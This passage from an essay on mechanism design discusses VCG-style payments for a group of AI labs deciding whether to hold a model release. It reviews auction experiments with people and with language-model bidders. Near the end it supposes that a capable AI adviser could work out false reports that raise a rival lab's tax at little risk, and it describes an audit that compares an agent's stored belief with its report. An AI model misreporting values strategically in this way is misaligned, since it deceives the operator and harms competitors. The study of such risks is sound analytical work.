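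The advice helped most among people who already understood the rules. Honest bidding rose from 21 to 52 percent among those with perfect quiz scores, and from 20 to 36 percent among the rest. Even so, 45 percent of all bids were too high. The outcome improved only slightly, from 96.7 to 97.7 percent of the highest possible total, because it was already close to the maximum.

A more ambitious remedy is to change the procedure so that people can see that honesty is their best choice without working out what others might do. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li called a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if, at any point where a participant could depart from honesty, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing. Unlike a sealed Vickrey auction, an auction in which the price rises until only one bidder is left meets this definition, because a bidder only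 has to decide whether the current price is still below their value. Li found that people played the honest strategy significantly more often in the rising-price auction, although both auctions give the same result when everyone is honest.

A rising price would also work for a release decision if only A and B were involved. The operator would raise a price from zero and ask each lab whether it would still pay that much to get its way. B would drop out at 4, and A would release the model and pay 4. B would lose 4 from the release if it dropped out earlier, and it can't do worse than that by staying in until 4. Staying in past 4 could only win B a hold for more than the 4 it would lose from the release.

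This no longer holds once C is added. B's honest choice is still to stop at 4, which may lead to a release and a loss of 4. But if B claims a larger loss, it might get the release held without paying anything, because C's loss alone could exceed A's gain. The best result of lying is now better than the worst result of honesty. Honesty is still B's best policy against any given set of reports, but B has to work through the cases to see it.

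The operator could simplify the choice for one lab, A, by collecting the other four reports first. It could then offer A the release at a price of 7, and A would only have to say yes or no. The other four would still have to submit numbers.

The mechanism with a single equilibrium is not an alternative for this decision because, according to 西條 and 大和, no procedure can have a single equilibrium and always choose the best option from a finite list if participants may value the options in any way. But it could help to set the length of a hold. With payments of this kind, the operator could average the labs' preferred delays and B would still do best to ask for the 12 months it wants, provided that each lab's losses grow with the square of the difference between the actual delay and the one it prefers.

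### Where VCG is in use

The best-known application of VCG is advertising. Facebook uses it to allocate advertising space, according to the published paper by Homma and co-authors. Ordinary Vickrey auctions are rare. Auctions in which winners pay their own bids are much more common, according to Masuda and colleagues, for example in government bond sales.

The operations researcher Michael Rothkopf published thirteen reasons in 2007 why the VCG process is not practical. Some would also apply to the labs, such as collusion, bidders with limited money and the disclosure of confidential valuations. Advertising auctions avoid or reduce many of these problems because they have advantages that a release decision lacks. Each sale is small, advertisers can adjust their bids after seeing many results, and software does the arithmetic. The platform also wants the revenue, so nobody has to find a harmless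 way to dispose of it.

The method has rarely been tried on public projects outside the laboratory. Nicolaus Tideman tried it with college fraternities in a study published in 1983, but Homma and co-authors do not count that study as a well-controlled test.

### AI agents as bidders and advisers

Labs would probably use AI systems to prepare their reports, and researchers have begun to test how such systems behave under truthful mechanisms. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had four language models bid in auctions with three bidders and values between $0 and $49. The table shows how far the average bid or drop-out price was from the true value.

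| Model | Sealed Vickrey auction | Rising-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

The models bid too low, whereas people tend to bid too high, but the rising price reduced both errors. Laying out the possible payoffs roughly halved the models' errors, while prompts to think about their opponents' beliefs made their play worse overall. Zhu and colleagues chose these models because they still made mistakes. More capable models already bid almost honestly, so a frontier lab's adviser would probably understand the rule.

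Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, found that a false bid can be as harmless for AI agents as for people. They ran 30 auctions with each of two Llama models, and the bidder with the highest value won every time. The larger model always bid its true value of 90, while the smaller one did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. Since the second-highest value was 65, the false bids seldom mattered, and someone checking only who won would not have noticed them.

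Agents have also been tested in matching procedures, which assign people to places such as schools. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, report that agents were honest much more often than people in comparable experiments. But their honesty did not closely match the theory, since one truthful procedure did not always produce more honest reports than another that is not strictly truthful.

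*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that when agents' preferences depend on their prompts, any VCG payments will fail to make honesty a dominant strategy for some choice of prompts. The pivot tax assumes that each participant has one fixed value. If A's adviser values the release at 9 under one prompt and at 6 under another, the tax doesn't help A decide which is right. That is a flaw in the adviser's estimate, though, and the usual proof applies once A has settled on what the release is worth to it.

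An auditor would want to distinguish a bad estimate from a deliberate lie. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test that records each agent's belief before the agent deals with the payment rule, then compares that belief with the agent's report. A lab could similarly have its adviser estimate the value of release before dealing with the payment rule, and store the answer with the operator. The lab could still influence the estimate through the data it supplied.

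A capable adviser could also work out which false reports would raise a rival's tax at little risk. None of these studies tested AI agents on a public project, where such a lie hurts a competitor.

### From students to expert teams

The participants in these experiments played for small sums. Healy's participants earned 40 to 50 cents a decision, and those in Homma and co-authors' payoff-table sessions earned about $33 for two hours. They would have had little reason to study the theory. A lab facing a $7 billion tax could hire auction theorists and spend weeks on its report, so the 10 percent rate Attiyeh and colleagues found is probably a poor forecast for labs.

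However, high stakes do not guarantee honesty. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that some applicants for American medical residencies misreport their preferences, although the matching system is well known and their careers depend on it. Labs would also get less practice than Healy's student participants, who had 50 rounds with the same values. A group of labs might decide on only a few releases a year, each with different stakes.

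Expertise could make some problems worse. A student who enters a harmless false number is usually confused or indifferent, but a lab might do it on purpose. The experiments provide little evidence about this because participants did not compete with each other outside the experiment. They are more useful for judging the instructions. If many intelligent people misunderstand the rule even after passing a quiz on it, the operator should explain it to each lab's board as well as its economists.

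Experimenters also know every true value because they assign it. In a real release decision, nobody will know what release is worth to B, perhaps not even B, so the operator could not tell what share of the reports had been honest, even after years of decisions.

The labs could, however, rehearse with the executives and advisers who would prepare the real reports. The operator would assign them values for imaginary releases and pay them according to the results. If they still misreported after advice and practice, the labs would learn this before billions were at stake. Truthful reports in a rehearsal would be weaker evidence, because they would not show what B would do with a real chance to raise A's tax.
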